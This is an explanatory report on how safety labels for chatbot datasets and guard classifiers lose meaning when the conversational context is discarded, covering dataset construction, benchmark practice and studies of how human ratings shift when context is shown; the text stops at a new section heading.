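# How much safety labels depend on conversational context that datasets discard

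## What is a safety label, and what can it leave out?

A safety label records a person's or a model's judgment that a piece of text is safe or unsafe under some policy. Companies and researchers who build chatbots collect thousands of these labels to teach language models which requests to decline, to train the filters that screen the models' inputs and outputs, and to evaluate the finished product. The labeled text is usually one message, or one message and its reply. But what people mean by a sentence depends on what they said before it, whom they are talking to and what is going on in their lives. A dataset builder who discards this context may also discard the reason for the label.

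### How a chat is built

A language model receives a chat as a list of messages, each with a role (who wrote it) and content (the text). Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a software library that runs such models, lists three common roles: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and "system" for directions on how the model should act. These directions, called the system prompt, usually come first and are written by the operator of the product. For example, a bank may tell the model to discuss only accounts, and a game studio may tell it to play a pirate. A character that the model or the user takes on is called a persona. The user and the model then take turns, and the model generates each reply from all the messages so far, which is why it can understand a question like "and the other one?"

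The people involved do not all see the same list of messages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, separates the directions into system messages, written by OpenAI, and "developer" messages, written by the firm that builds an application. Users may not know that either kind exists. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software keeps only part of it, favoring the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts remain. OpenAI replaced this version of the document in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version has a subsection headed "consider context carefully," on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people intend.

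### What an annotator does

The annotator is a person, often a paid crowdworker, or another language model, and is given some text, a written policy and a form to fill in. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes how this worked for the first safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group. Annotators judged whether a model's reply, given the prompt, created or increased a risk of harm, and a reply counted as unsafe if any part of it was unsafe. Under the guidelines, annotators also had to assume that the user was talking to a general-purpose assistant and lived in Northern America or Western Europe, so they all worked with the same imagined user.

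Policies can be far longer than this. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a separate document for each category of harm, with over 300 lines for harassment. A language model reads the full document for every conversation it labels. The aim is to base labels on the document rather than the annotator's own assumptions. But an annotator can't apply a rule about threats against people without knowing whether the message is about a person.

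The *target message* is the message or reply being labeled. *Context* is anything outside the target message that affects its meaning, such as earlier turns, persona, system prompt, or the user's circumstances. An annotator who saw only the target message gives a *context-free label*, and one who also saw its context gives an *in-context label*. The same reply can have both. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) first had workers judge replies on their own. Workers then reassessed the replies that had passed, this time with the conversation in view, because the dataset was meant to hold replies whose harm appears only in context.

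### Four things a label can be about

The *unit of annotation* is the stretch of text that one label applies to. It may be a request, a reply, an exchange (a request and its reply) or a whole conversation.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish the harmfulness of a request from the safety of an exchange. In their example, a user asks how to get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password, which is a harmful request whichever model receives it. One model declines and offers help to anyone locked out of their own network, so that exchange is safe. Another starts listing steps, which makes the exchange unsafe. They define an exchange's label by whether the reply complies with a malicious intent, so assigning it requires both the request and the reply.

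A label on the reply alone records only whether that text contains something harmful. For *WildGuard*, a dataset and filter for chatbot safety, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) showed annotators each request with its reply but asked about the two separately. Annotators were to judge each without letting the other affect them. They were also asked whether the reply was a refusal, which needs its own question because a harm label cannot distinguish a refusal from a harmless answer. For example, a user who asks "How to kill a Python process?" wants to stop a computer program. A correct answer and a mistaken refusal to assist with violence are both harmless.

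Labeling a whole conversation requires a rule for combining judgments about its turns. Under the rule in *SAGE* (2025), a framework for testing chatbots, one problematic reply makes the entire conversation problematic. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which deals with AI companions, uses the same rule and adds that only the assistant's messages can break the policy, while the user's messages count as context. A conversation is therefore labeled safe if the user says appalling things and the companion handles them well. A *conversation-level label* of "unsafe" means that at least one reply was problematic, but most of the turns may be safe. The *SAGE* form also has a field for the number of the turn where the harm occurred.

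Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that many datasets contain a prompt and a reply but only one label, and that annotators told to judge the reply may judge the whole exchange instead, or the reverse. If a vicious question and a polite refusal share the label "unsafe", the label is correct for the question but wrong for the refusal.

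### What lies outside the message

The most basic context that earlier turns provide is what words refer to. Without those turns, a reader can't tell who "him" is, or what "the second one" and "do it again" refer to.

Context also indicates why someone is asking. A question about opening a lock without a key seems harmless from a student on a locksmith's course, but suspicious from someone who has just mentioned when a neighbor will be away on holiday. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) draws on CASE-Bench, an earlier dataset that pairs each of its 450 queries with one context meant to make it safe and one meant to make it unsafe.

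Context also shows who is speaking and whether they mean it. A person who repeats a slur may be reporting what someone shouted at them. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) contains pairs of dialogues that end in exactly the same sentence, but the earlier turns show that one speaker is reporting or opposing a view and the other is endorsing it or recruiting for it. Similarly, when two people write a story together, a villain's threat is a line of dialogue, and only the turns that set up the story, or a system prompt that contains the persona, show this.

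In these cases, context often shows that an alarming message is harmless, but it can also reveal a risk in a bland one. *DailySafe* (2026) consists of everyday tasks that a user works through over several turns, with photographs. Each task leads up to a "critical turn", at which a routine request may result in unsafe guidance if the model overlooks a condition established earlier. In a hypothetical case, a photograph in the second turn shows a lamp with a frayed cord, and in the fifth the user asks which way the switch turns. An annotator who sees only the fifth turn has no reason to label it unsafe.

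The user's situation matters most when labeling replies. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) ties each safety label to the user's preceding message, because the same kind of response may support someone with a small worry and harm someone in acute danger. "Some time alone might do you good" is fair advice after a noisy week at work but bad advice for someone who has hinted at suicide. Some of this context may never appear in the chat. If a user doesn't mention being thirteen, even an annotator with the complete transcript won't know it.

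### One message, three histories

Take the message "How much would put him to sleep for good?" and an annotator who must mark the request safe or unsafe.

In one chat, the user has spent several turns talking about their old dog. The vet has found a tumor, the dog no longer eats, and the appointment is on Thursday. "Him" refers to the dog, "put to sleep" means euthanized by a vet, and the user wants to know what will happen. The request is safe. A good reply explains that the vet works out the dose and describes what the owner will see. A strict policy might still keep exact quantities out of the reply, but the question would not be a threat.

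In another chat, the user has been raging about a brother-in-law who owes him money, and has just written that he wants the man out of his life. He then sends the same nine words. In this context, he is asking for a lethal dose for a person, so the request is unsafe.

The label on a reply can also flip. "It won't hurt him, and you are doing the kind thing" comforts the dog's owner but encourages the other user to kill. A flat refusal is a reasonable answer to the other user but would be a little cruel to the dog's owner.

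| What came before | Who "him" is | Label on the request | Label on the reply "It won't hurt him, and you are doing the kind thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A talk with the vet about a dying dog | The dog | Safe | Safe |
| A quarrel with a relative | The brother-in-law | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Nothing that the annotator can see | Unknown | Depends on the missing history | Depends on the missing history |

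Without the conversation history, the annotator has to guess who "him" is, although the user knew. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) distinguishes speakers who have not yet decided what they want from speakers who have, but whose wording allows another reading. Both of these users belong to the second group, so each of their messages has a correct reading, but the annotator cannot see the turns that establish it.

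Let *m* be the message and *h* the history. The correct label *f*(*m*, *h*) depends on both, with *f*(*m*, vet) = safe and *f*(*m*, quarrel) = unsafe. A context-free label *g*(*m*) depends only on the message, so it is the same for both users and wrong for one of them. More careful annotators or a longer policy would not fix this.

Some messages have no history because the user opened the chat with them. In that case no context has been discarded, and the model can sensibly ask for more. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes directions for the model to ask one short clarifying question before answering if missing context could change which policy applies. An annotator has nobody to ask and, in a file of bare messages, can't tell a genuine opening message from one taken from later in a conversation. Rao and colleagues gave their annotators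 an "unsure" option, which lets them record their uncertainty, but a filter must still allow or block the message.

### Where the labels go, and two ways to be wrong

Safety labels have three main uses. Developers use them to train *guard classifiers*, models that mark prompts or replies as safe or unsafe so that a product can block the unsafe ones. They also use labels in *refusal training*, which teaches a chatbot to decline requests labeled harmful in its training data. Finally, they use labels to build *benchmarks*, fixed tests with an answer key, to compare models.

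In each use, a label can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* marks something safe as unsafe, and a *miss* marks something unsafe as safe. If the bare message about "him" is labeled unsafe, a guard classifier trained on it will block the dog's owner, which is a false alarm. If the message is labeled safe, the classifier will pass the man with the grudge, which is a miss. In refusal training, false alarms lead to *over-refusal*, where the model declines acceptable requests. In a benchmark, a false alarm makes the answer key wrong, so a model that responds appropriately to the grieving owner loses a point.

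Some false alarms occur even when the filter has all the context it needs. Blocking the question about killing a Python process is an error in interpreting the word "killing," which a better filter would fix. But even the best filter would need the earlier turns to judge the message about "him."

### Missing context and ordinary disagreement

Annotators also disagree when no context is missing. Two people can read the same full transcript, understand the policy in the same way, and still disagree about whether a joke about a religion is harmful. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) distinguish between disagreement among reasonable people who understand the task but hold different opinions and disagreement that arises because the task is underspecified. Oesterling and colleagues divide the causes differently, into annotators who misunderstand or misapply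 the task, policy wording that leaves room for interpretation, and real differences in values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes a dispute over principles among psychiatrists who judged whether an AI's responses were therapeutically appropriate, which a longer transcript would not obviously resolve.

Missing context also leads to split votes. One annotator takes "him" to mean a dog and the other a relative, though they may agree entirely about the policy and how it applies in each case. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) makes the general point that two annotators on a language task can bring different contextual assumptions to the same text and reach different, reasonable judgments. Showing both annotators the history reveals which kind of disagreement they have. If the split disappears, context was missing, but if it remains with all the relevant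 facts in view, the cause lies in the policy or in the annotators. Taking a majority vote on the message alone skips this step and may count guesses about "him" as opinions about safety.

Agreement between annotators does not prove that the context was unnecessary, either. If three annotators all picture the brother-in-law, they will score well on the usual agreement statistics, but their label will be wrong for the dog's owner. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), on spoken dialogues, instructs raters to consider every turn and not to "fill in" missing information with guesses, but a rater who sees just the message can avoid guessing only by declining to choose a label. For *ProsocialDialog* (2022), a set of conversations about questionable behavior, annotators wrote a one-sentence reason beside each label, since labels alone "wash away the implications behind the decisions." Anyone checking the data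 could spot the guess from a reason such as "he wants to poison someone," but not from the label "unsafe" alone.

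## Where in the making of a dataset does the context get lost?

Researchers make a safety dataset by collecting text, splitting it into items, filtering the items, labeling those that remain and publishing the result. Other researchers then build new datasets from it. Context can be lost at any of these steps, but most of it is lost when the text is split into items, before annotators see it.

### Collecting the text

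Many safety datasets never contained a conversation. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Seventy were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Language models generated every entry in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. Very few datasets contain natural exchanges between users and chatbots. A prompt a researcher made up has no earlier turns and no real user, so if it is ambiguous, there is no missing context that would settle its meaning. The annotator can only apply a convention, such as MLCommons' imagined user from Northern America or Western Europe.

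Collections of real chats start out with much more context. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts, and gathered about a million conversations. Each request to their server contained the whole conversation so far, which let them join the turns into complete chats. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations from links that users of five chat products had posted publicly. They object that earlier collections ran every model through one plain interface and so lost things like source citations and visible reasoning. ShareChat keeps these where the product shows them, but its list of recorded fields does not include the system prompt.

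### Cutting conversations into items

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *ToxicChat* to test toxicity filters on real messages to a chatbot, because existing tests came mostly from social media. They sampled two weeks of traffic from a public demo of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, and collected 10,166 examples, about 7% of them toxic. They studied only the first round of each chat, which excluded every follow-up question from the start.

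Two other teams made the same cut in a collection from Anthropic of people's deliberate attempts to get an AI assistant to produce harmful replies. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) used the collection to train Meta's first guard classifier of that name. They kept only the first human message from each conversation. One of Meta's models then wrote new replies, some cooperating and some refusing, and Meta's in-house testers labeled the messages and replies separately. This produced 13,997 pairs of messages and replies. Llama Guard accepts conversations of several turns, but none of these training examples goes beyond one exchange.

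Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, also kept only the question that opened each conversation. Some were too terse or incomplete to stand alone, so the team added context. This is better than making annotators guess at a fragment, but the repaired question reflects the researchers' interpretation as well as the user's words. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, then generated several answers to each question. Crowdworkers labeled each question and answer as a single unit, because Ji and colleagues thought that scoring the two separately would block too many questions that a good answer could make harmless.

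The test items in WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the WildGuard filter, also pair one request with one reply. They include both synthetic and human-written examples. The filter's published template, which Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* reproduces, has slots for the user's request and the reply but none for earlier turns.

When a dataset keeps only the opening message of each conversation, its labels can't be wrong for lack of earlier turns, because there were none, though they can still be wrong for lack of a system prompt or facts about the user. But this selection leaves out every case in which the same words are safe after one history and unsafe after another, so a classifier trained on the dataset isn't trained to tell such cases apart. This becomes a problem when someone runs the classifier on a later message in a chat.

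WildChat has 1,039,785 conversations and 2,639,415 turns, where a turn is a user's message plus the reply. Keeping only the first turn of each conversation would discard 61% of those turns. It would discard 78% of the turns in ShareChat, where conversations average 4.62 turns, and 38% in a later, larger release of WildChat, based on the totals that Yan and colleagues give. Every message that needs its history is in the discarded turns, but many of those turns make sense alone, so these percentages are upper limits on the share of messages that need their history.

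Cutting a conversation after its opening can also remove the request that made it harmful. HarmfulQA, another 2023 dataset, gives a safe and a harmful conversation for each opening. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (September 2026), Campbell, Abbas and colleagues used it to train a model to correct harmful replies, but kept only the first reply from each conversation. In their worked example, the user says they have a question about psychology and asks for help. The harmful reply immediately explains how to manipulate someone, while the safe reply asks what the user would like to know. The remaining text contains no request about manipulation. A model can still learn from this pair not to volunteer such advice, but the pair doesn't show how to answer once the user has explained what they want. HarmfulQA supplied 46,549 training samples, more than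 the project's other two sources combined.

The review of 144 datasets by Röttger and colleagues doesn't count single-turn and multi-turn sets separately, but someone could produce the count from their spreadsheet, which records the unit of each dataset's entries as free text. By far the most common format, with 88 datasets, is the chat-style prompt, such as an open-ended question or an instruction. This suggests that the single request is the norm, though the review also includes conversational sets such as ProsocialDialog. The review also doesn't cover what companies do in private. Among 29 releases of leading models that Röttger and colleagues examined, 16 came with safety results, and 11 of those relied at least partly on undisclosed data.

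### Filtering out what is hard to judge

After cutting, researchers remove items that look useless. Lin and colleagues dropped prompts of fewer than three words, citing an earlier study by John Pavlopoulos and others, which they took to show that judging toxicity in a dialogue requires context. They removed the messages rather than supplying the context.

The rule had less effect in their case than it could have, because the first-round cut had already removed every follow-up like "do it again" and "what about him?" The short messages that remained were openings, with no earlier turns to restore. Applied to a whole conversation, the same rule would remove the messages that a reader can't interpret without context. Together, the two rules kept the items most dependent on context from reaching an annotator.

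An automatic filter then decided which messages a person would read. Lin and colleagues used Perspective API, a Google tool trained on comments from sites such as Wikipedia to score the toxicity of text. At its recommended threshold of 0.7, it found only 2.7% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat, so they lowered the threshold to about 0.04 and accepted anything below that as non-toxic. As a result, 4,668 of the first 7,599 messages got no human label. In a trial, the filter missed 1 of 48 toxic messages, which is good enough for opening messages. But the trial included no later turns, so it can't be used to estimate how often the filter would pass a bland message that follows alarming ones. A team reusing the method on full conversations would have to repeat the trial on them.

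### Labeling one turn at a time

Lin and colleagues tested whether seeing the chatbot's reply helps a classifier recognize toxic prompts. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to do this from the prompt alone, the reply alone, or both. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic messages that are flagged) and is 100 for a perfect classifier. The model scored 72.1 with the prompt alone, 63.3 with the reply alone, and 72.6 with both. With standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.6 points over five training runs, the half-point gain is too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. The researchers had expected the reply to help more, because an apology from a chatbot often follows a bad request, and they concluded that replies might not be helpful.

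The result is fair but narrow. The reply comes after the target message, and in ToxicChat it came from a 2023 chatbot that often went along with bad requests. Earlier turns would identify "him" or establish that two people are writing a story, but ToxicChat has none to test.

A dataset can keep whole conversations and still label them without context. Zhao and colleagues labeled WildChat turn by turn with Detoxify, an open toxicity model, and OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial filter. Yan and colleagues later ran both classifiers on ShareChat. The table shows the share of turns each tool flagged.

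| Turns tagged | Detoxify | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, users | 8.12% | 6.05% |
| WildChat, chatbots | 3.91% | 5.18% |
| ShareChat, users | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| ShareChat, chatbots | 1.6% | 3.2% |

The tools flag fairly similar numbers of messages, but often different ones. In WildChat, at least one tool flagged 10.46% of user turns and both flagged only 3.73%, so they agreed on about 36% of the turns that either flagged. For chatbot turns, the figure is 38%. The tools agree on 93% of all user turns only because most messages are so plainly harmless that neither tool flags them. In ShareChat, Detoxify flags more user turns than Moderation does, but Moderation flags twice as many chatbot turns as Detoxify.

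Detoxify and Moderation may disagree for reasons other than missing context. They have different training data and different categories of harm, and would probably disagree about complete transcripts too. When Zhao and colleagues checked turns that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic, so a good part of the disagreement comes from each tool missing things that the other catches. The figures do show that a turn's tag depends heavily on which tool produced it, and a researcher who treats either set of tags as the truth about WildChat will miss whatever that tool missed.

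There are also signs that the surrounding turns would help in judging a single turn. Moderation classifies 88.51% of the toxic user turns in WildChat as sexual, and in a sample of 1,000 conversations, assistance or creative writing was the largest category of request, at 61.9%. Some flagged turns are presumably lines in a story, and whether they break a policy may depend on details given only in an earlier turn, such as the characters' ages. In ShareChat, conversations with more toxic user turns also have more toxic replies, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66 across the five products and two tools, though part of that correlation may come from chatbots repeating the user's words.

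### Releasing the data, and using them again

Researchers remove personal details from conversations before publishing them. For both WildChat and ShareChat, software removed names, telephone numbers, email addresses and similar details. This is plainly right, but it occasionally removes useful context. "How do I put Biscuit to sleep?" is probably about a pet, but masking the name removes the word that suggests this.

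Datasets that reuse entries from older ones also inherit the loss of context. In the review by Röttger and colleagues, 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their entries from older ones, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. Campbell and colleagues, for example, also drew on BeaverTails, whose questions came largely from the openings of Anthropic's conversations and whose answers came from Alpaca-7B. They paired its safe answers with its unsafe ones and had Granite Guardian, IBM's guard classifier, relabel the results. To find out what the original user said next, a reader would have to search Anthropic's files for the question. Benchmarks assembled from other benchmarks have the same problem. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which introduces a dataset that does include multi-turn conversations, notes that the earlier GuardBench inherits the limitations of the sets it combines.

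Researchers who preserve conversations in a dataset sometimes split them later for training. When Zhao and colleagues trained a chatbot on their dataset WildChat, they split every conversation longer than 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) into several, so the later pieces begin mid-conversation.

### Why researchers discard context

Dataset makers discard context mainly because reading it takes a lot of work, not because they are careless. In ShareChat, a user's message averages 135 tokens and a reply 1,115, so an average conversation runs to roughly 5,800 tokens. An annotator who reads the whole conversation before judging one user message reads about forty times as much text as the message alone. Lin and colleagues describe even their short items as highly costly to label, because the material required annotators they could trust, and they valued the automatic filter for saving about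 60% of the work.

Privacy is another reason to discard context. Lin and colleagues did all the labeling themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers, because user messages can contain personal information. Longer transcripts contain more of it, and masking names protects people less in them, since an illness, a job and a small town may together identify someone. An annotator would often need these same details to judge a reply properly.

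Researchers also made some of the cuts because of what they were building. Inan and colleagues and Ji and colleagues both wanted fresh replies from a model of their choice. Once a new reply replaces the old one, the user's next message no longer responds to what came before it, so keeping it would produce a conversation that never happened. Campbell and colleagues explain their cut by saying that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the desired output, requires only one response and one correction. That only partly explains the cut, because the input to such training can include a long history. A better reason is that HarmfulQA's safe and harmful conversations share only their opening. The histories differ from the second reply onward, so a safe reply to one conversation doesn't correct a harmful reply to another.

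Habit plays a part as well, though this is harder to prove. Social media moderation works on posts and comments, and a post is an obvious unit because it has one author, one text and one decision to leave it up or take it down. Researchers who moved on to chatbots brought the same tools with them. ToxicChat was meant to move away from social-media data, yet it took its definition of toxicity from a 2019 competition on offensive language in social media and used Perspective API for filtering. Inan and colleagues list four reasons why existing moderation tools fall short for chatbots. The tools enforce a fixed policy, run on small models, don't allow custom training and don't distinguish the user from the assistant. The list doesn't mention that the tools might need to see earlier turns.

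Finally, short items make comparison easy. Every classifier can accept a single message, regardless of its template or input limit, and two teams that test on the same messages can compare their scores directly. A test becomes more useful for comparison as more teams adopt it, which helps explain why datasets remain in use after the chatbots they came from are gone.

### What guard classifiers are compared on in 2026

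The test sets have stayed in use much longer than the models, which have changed a great deal since 2023. Meta has replaced the original Llama Guard several times, and hardly anyone would now choose Vicuna or Alpaca-7B as a chatbot.

In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in partnership with NVIDIA, compared current guard classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and 4, Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian, Google's ShieldGemma, OpenAI's moderation service and several of NVIDIA's own Nemotron models. Each classified the same 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardMix's test set and 450 from XSTest, a 2023 set that pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones that contain alarming words. The main score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the three sets, so XSTest's 450 handmade prompts count as much as ToxicChat's 5,083 real ones.

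The comparison covered prompts only. WildGuardMix's test set also has labeled replies, but Artificial Analysis did not score them, and it left the reply slot empty in classifier templates that have one. Granite Guardian's instructions are to use "all available information, including conversations, documents, and tools", but in this test it received only one message. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models exempts harmless mentions of a sensitive topic in fiction, education or news, but a single message may not show that it is part of a story.

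Other old datasets are still used too. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, another comparison from 2026, tests 14 classifiers on 79,331 samples from BeaverTails, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and RealToxicityPrompts. RealToxicityPrompts dates from 2020 and consists of sentences from English web pages, with toxicity scores from Perspective API. It was originally meant to test how a model would continue a piece of text, and Röttger and colleagues think datasets of this kind poorly reflect how people use chatbots today.

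These comparisons are still useful because they measure how well a classifier handles an isolated message, and some products screen messages one at a time. But a high rank is weak evidence that a classifier will handle the fifth turn of a conversation well, so a developer choosing a filter for a companion app or a tutoring service would need to test that separately. Artificial Analysis says classifiers should next be scored on multi-turn conversations and on tool calls, the steps in which a model operates other software, as well as on single prompts.

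## How often do people change their verdict when they see the context?

Researchers measure the effect of context by having people rate the same text with and without it. On randomly chosen online comments, about one label in twenty changes. But few comments in such samples count as toxic at all, and among those few, changed labels can outnumber stable ones. Most of these experiments use arguments between people online, so the label is "toxic" or "hateful" rather than "unsafe." In the main experiment on requests to a chatbot, the researchers wrote contexts intended to change the verdict.

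### Random comments and the comment before

Lin and colleagues dropped very short prompts from ToxicChat because of an experiment with Wikipedia comments. In that experiment, reported in *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) picked 250 comments at random from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. They defined a toxic comment as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. One group of crowdworkers saw only the comment. The other group also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment in the thread (the "parent"). Nobody belonged to both groups, so no rater could remember the context from an earlier round. Three people from each group rated each comment, and the researchers averaged each group's ratings and rounded the result to a yes or a no.

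The two groups' labels differed on 13 of the 250 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were labeled toxic only by the group that saw the context, and four only by the group that didn't. In one of the four, the commenter asked how someone might interpret something and suggested two readings, both about gay people and fire. The comment looks abusive on its own, but the parent commenter had worried that people might misread the flame on top of a gay pride emblem. Another comment, containing the phrase "Pigs Are People Too", was labeled toxic only by raters who could see that it answered a question about a lesbian user.

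In trial runs that displayed more of the thread, workers tended to ignore all of the context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues therefore showed only the title and the parent comment, and added a question that raters could not answer carefully without reading the parent: "Was the parent comment less, more, or equally toxic?" But this question made the group with context think about toxicity twice per comment and the other group only once, so context was not the only difference between them. The groups were also small, with 23 people rating without context and 19 with it, so a few strict or lenient raters could have shifted the totals.

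Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, worked on a larger scale, with 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, a collection of comments on news sites. An earlier project had already collected about ten context-free ratings for each post. Xenos and colleagues hired five new raters per post and showed them the parent as well. Instead of comparing only yes-or-no labels, they compared the share of raters who called each post toxic. Let *a*(*m*) be that share without context and *b*(*m*) the share with it. The *context sensitivity* of a message *m* is then

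δ(*m*) = *a*(*m*) − *b*(*m*)

A positive value means that the message looked worse alone. One post asked, "Do all Chinese look alike to you?" and accused the other person of bigotry. Without context, 70% of raters called it toxic. None did once they saw the parent, which complained that "they" had ruined their own country's environment and were now coming to do the same here, so the post's sensitivity is 0.7. For a post that called someone a tattletale, the share of raters who called it toxic rose from about 37% without context to 80% with it, a sensitivity of −0.43.

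Shifts of that size were rare. The share stayed the same for 66.1% of posts, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. After the researchers converted the shares to yes-or-no labels, about 5.3% of posts had a different label, almost the same proportion as on Wikipedia.

The share of raters who called a post toxic fell more often than it rose, partly because ten people rated each post without context and only five with it. Suppose 2% of people would call a certain post toxic whether or not they saw the parent. A panel of ten has an 18% chance of including at least one such person, and a panel of five has a 10% chance. The measured share would then fall for about 17% of posts like this and rise for about 9%, even though context had no effect. The difference in panel size can produce at most two falls for every rise. The actual ratio was about two and a half, so something else also lowered the scores.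 It may have been the context or the new raters, whom Xenos and colleagues recruited separately when the dataset was already years old.

### A small share of comments, a large share of the toxic ones

The 5.2% figure is a share of all comments, including the great majority that no context could make toxic. Dataset builders care most about the positive examples, because those teach a classifier what to catch. In the Wikipedia sample, raters labeled 11 comments toxic without context and 16 with it, and only 7 comments were in both groups. If the in-context labels are right, the raters without context missed 9 of the 16 toxic comments (56%) and wrongly flagged 4 of the 11 they labeled toxic (36%). These percentages rest on very few comments, and another sample of 250 could give quite different ones, but they describe the toxic class far better than the 5.2% does.

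Tweets show the same pattern with larger numbers. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) re-analyzed about 8,000 tweets that Menini and others had asked crowdworkers to label twice. The same group rated the tweets first without context and then, three months later, with one to five earlier tweets shown. Each label was the majority vote of three raters. Between the rounds, 1,070 labels changed, which Anuchitanukul and colleagues put at 12% of the total. Of these changes, 81% were from toxic to non-toxic.

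They also report that context halved the number of tweets labeled toxic. Together, these figures imply that roughly 1,300 tweets were labeled toxic in the first round and about two-thirds of them lost the label in the second. A classifier trained on the first round would therefore have learned what counts as toxic mostly from tweets that the same group of people later considered harmless.

Many of those tweets contained swearing without hostility. One came from a basketball fan cheering for the Chicago Bulls, and another praised mongooses for killing snakes, in reply to news of a man found inside a python. In a sample of 250 changed labels, 69% of the changes from toxic to non-toxic followed a neutral conversation. Changes from non-toxic to toxic most often followed a hostile conversation (42%), and some depended on sarcasm that readers could recognize only from the earlier exchange.

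### Which way do the labels move?

Seeing the context made people more lenient on Twitter and, less clearly, on the news sites, but stricter on Wikipedia. The 250 Wikipedia comments are weak evidence by themselves. Nine of the 13 changes went toward "toxic", and if each change were equally likely to go either way, nine or more would do so about 13% of the time.

Better evidence comes from a second Wikipedia sample of 20,000 more comments, labeled for Pavlopoulos and colleagues. One group of raters saw 10,000 comments alone and labeled 59 toxic. A second group, recruited separately, saw a different 10,000 with the title and parent comment and labeled 151 toxic. Because the comments differed, we can't count individual changes in verdict, but a 2.5-fold difference between two large random samples is very unlikely to be chance. It could still reflect differences between the two groups of raters.

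Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak controlled for this in *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech* (2022) by using the same ten raters throughout, all master's students who had each labeled tens of thousands of comments before. The group first labeled 10,759 YouTube comments on videos about COVID-19, reading whole threads in order. Two weeks later it labeled the same comments shuffled and without their threads, and no student received the same comment in both rounds. The students considered 28.4% of comments unacceptable (vulgar, offensive or violent) with context and 25.9% without it.

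The overall shift was slight, but it was much larger for violence, the rarest and most serious category. The researchers paired each comment's in-context ratings with its context-free ones. In 62 pairs, the comment was rated violent in context and acceptable alone, and the reverse was true in 23. For example, both students who saw "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb" alone found it acceptable, while both who knew it was posted under a video of the US president meeting members of Congress called it violent.

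On Reddit, the effect of context depended on the raters' politics. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023) had raters judge 1,500 comments that moderators had removed, and showed half of the raters the title and image of the original post. A majority of raters called 28.1% of the comments toxic without context and 31.1% with it. In a batch of 500 comments rated by people of different political leanings, the figure rose from 27.4% to 34.8% among left-leaning raters and from 23.4% to 31.0% among centrists, but fell from 10.2% to 4.8% among right-leaning raters. Because these changes go in opposite directions, an average over all raters hides a large part of the effect.

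The Reddit result is also harder to interpret because the two groups answered slightly different questions. Raters with context judged the whole item, including the post's title and image, and in 15.7% of their toxic judgments they blamed only the title or image. Raters labeled the item toxic in 33.5% of individual votes without context and 37.9% with it. Excluding the votes based only on the title or image lowers the second figure to about 32%. By that measure, people judged the comments themselves no more harshly in context, and the apparent increase came from a change in what they were labeling.

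Later papers have made the conflict harder to follow by misreporting earlier ones. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos (2021) wrote in *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection*, an earlier workshop version of the news-site study, that the Wikipedia raters perceived fewer posts as toxic with context. The longer version repeats this, but the published counts rose with context in both Wikipedia samples, from 11 to 16 and from 59 to 151. Ljubešić and colleagues then wrote that context produced more toxic labels in the news-site study, when it produced fewer.

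The counts are consistent with each other if context can raise the count for one kind of text and lower it for another. In the first round, raters labeled about one tweet in six toxic, often because of a swear word, so context could remove many false alarms. Without context, raters labeled only 4.4% of the small Wikipedia sample and 0.6% of the large one toxic. Context can hardly lower totals that small, but it can reveal plenty of sarcasm and veiled insults in polite language. This explanation is plausible but untested, since no team ran the same design on both kinds of text.

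A team cannot correct a safety dataset's context-free labels by making them all stricter or all more lenient. Even within the Wikipedia sample, where the net change was five comments, seeing the context made some labels stricter and others more lenient.

### Labels also move when nobody adds context

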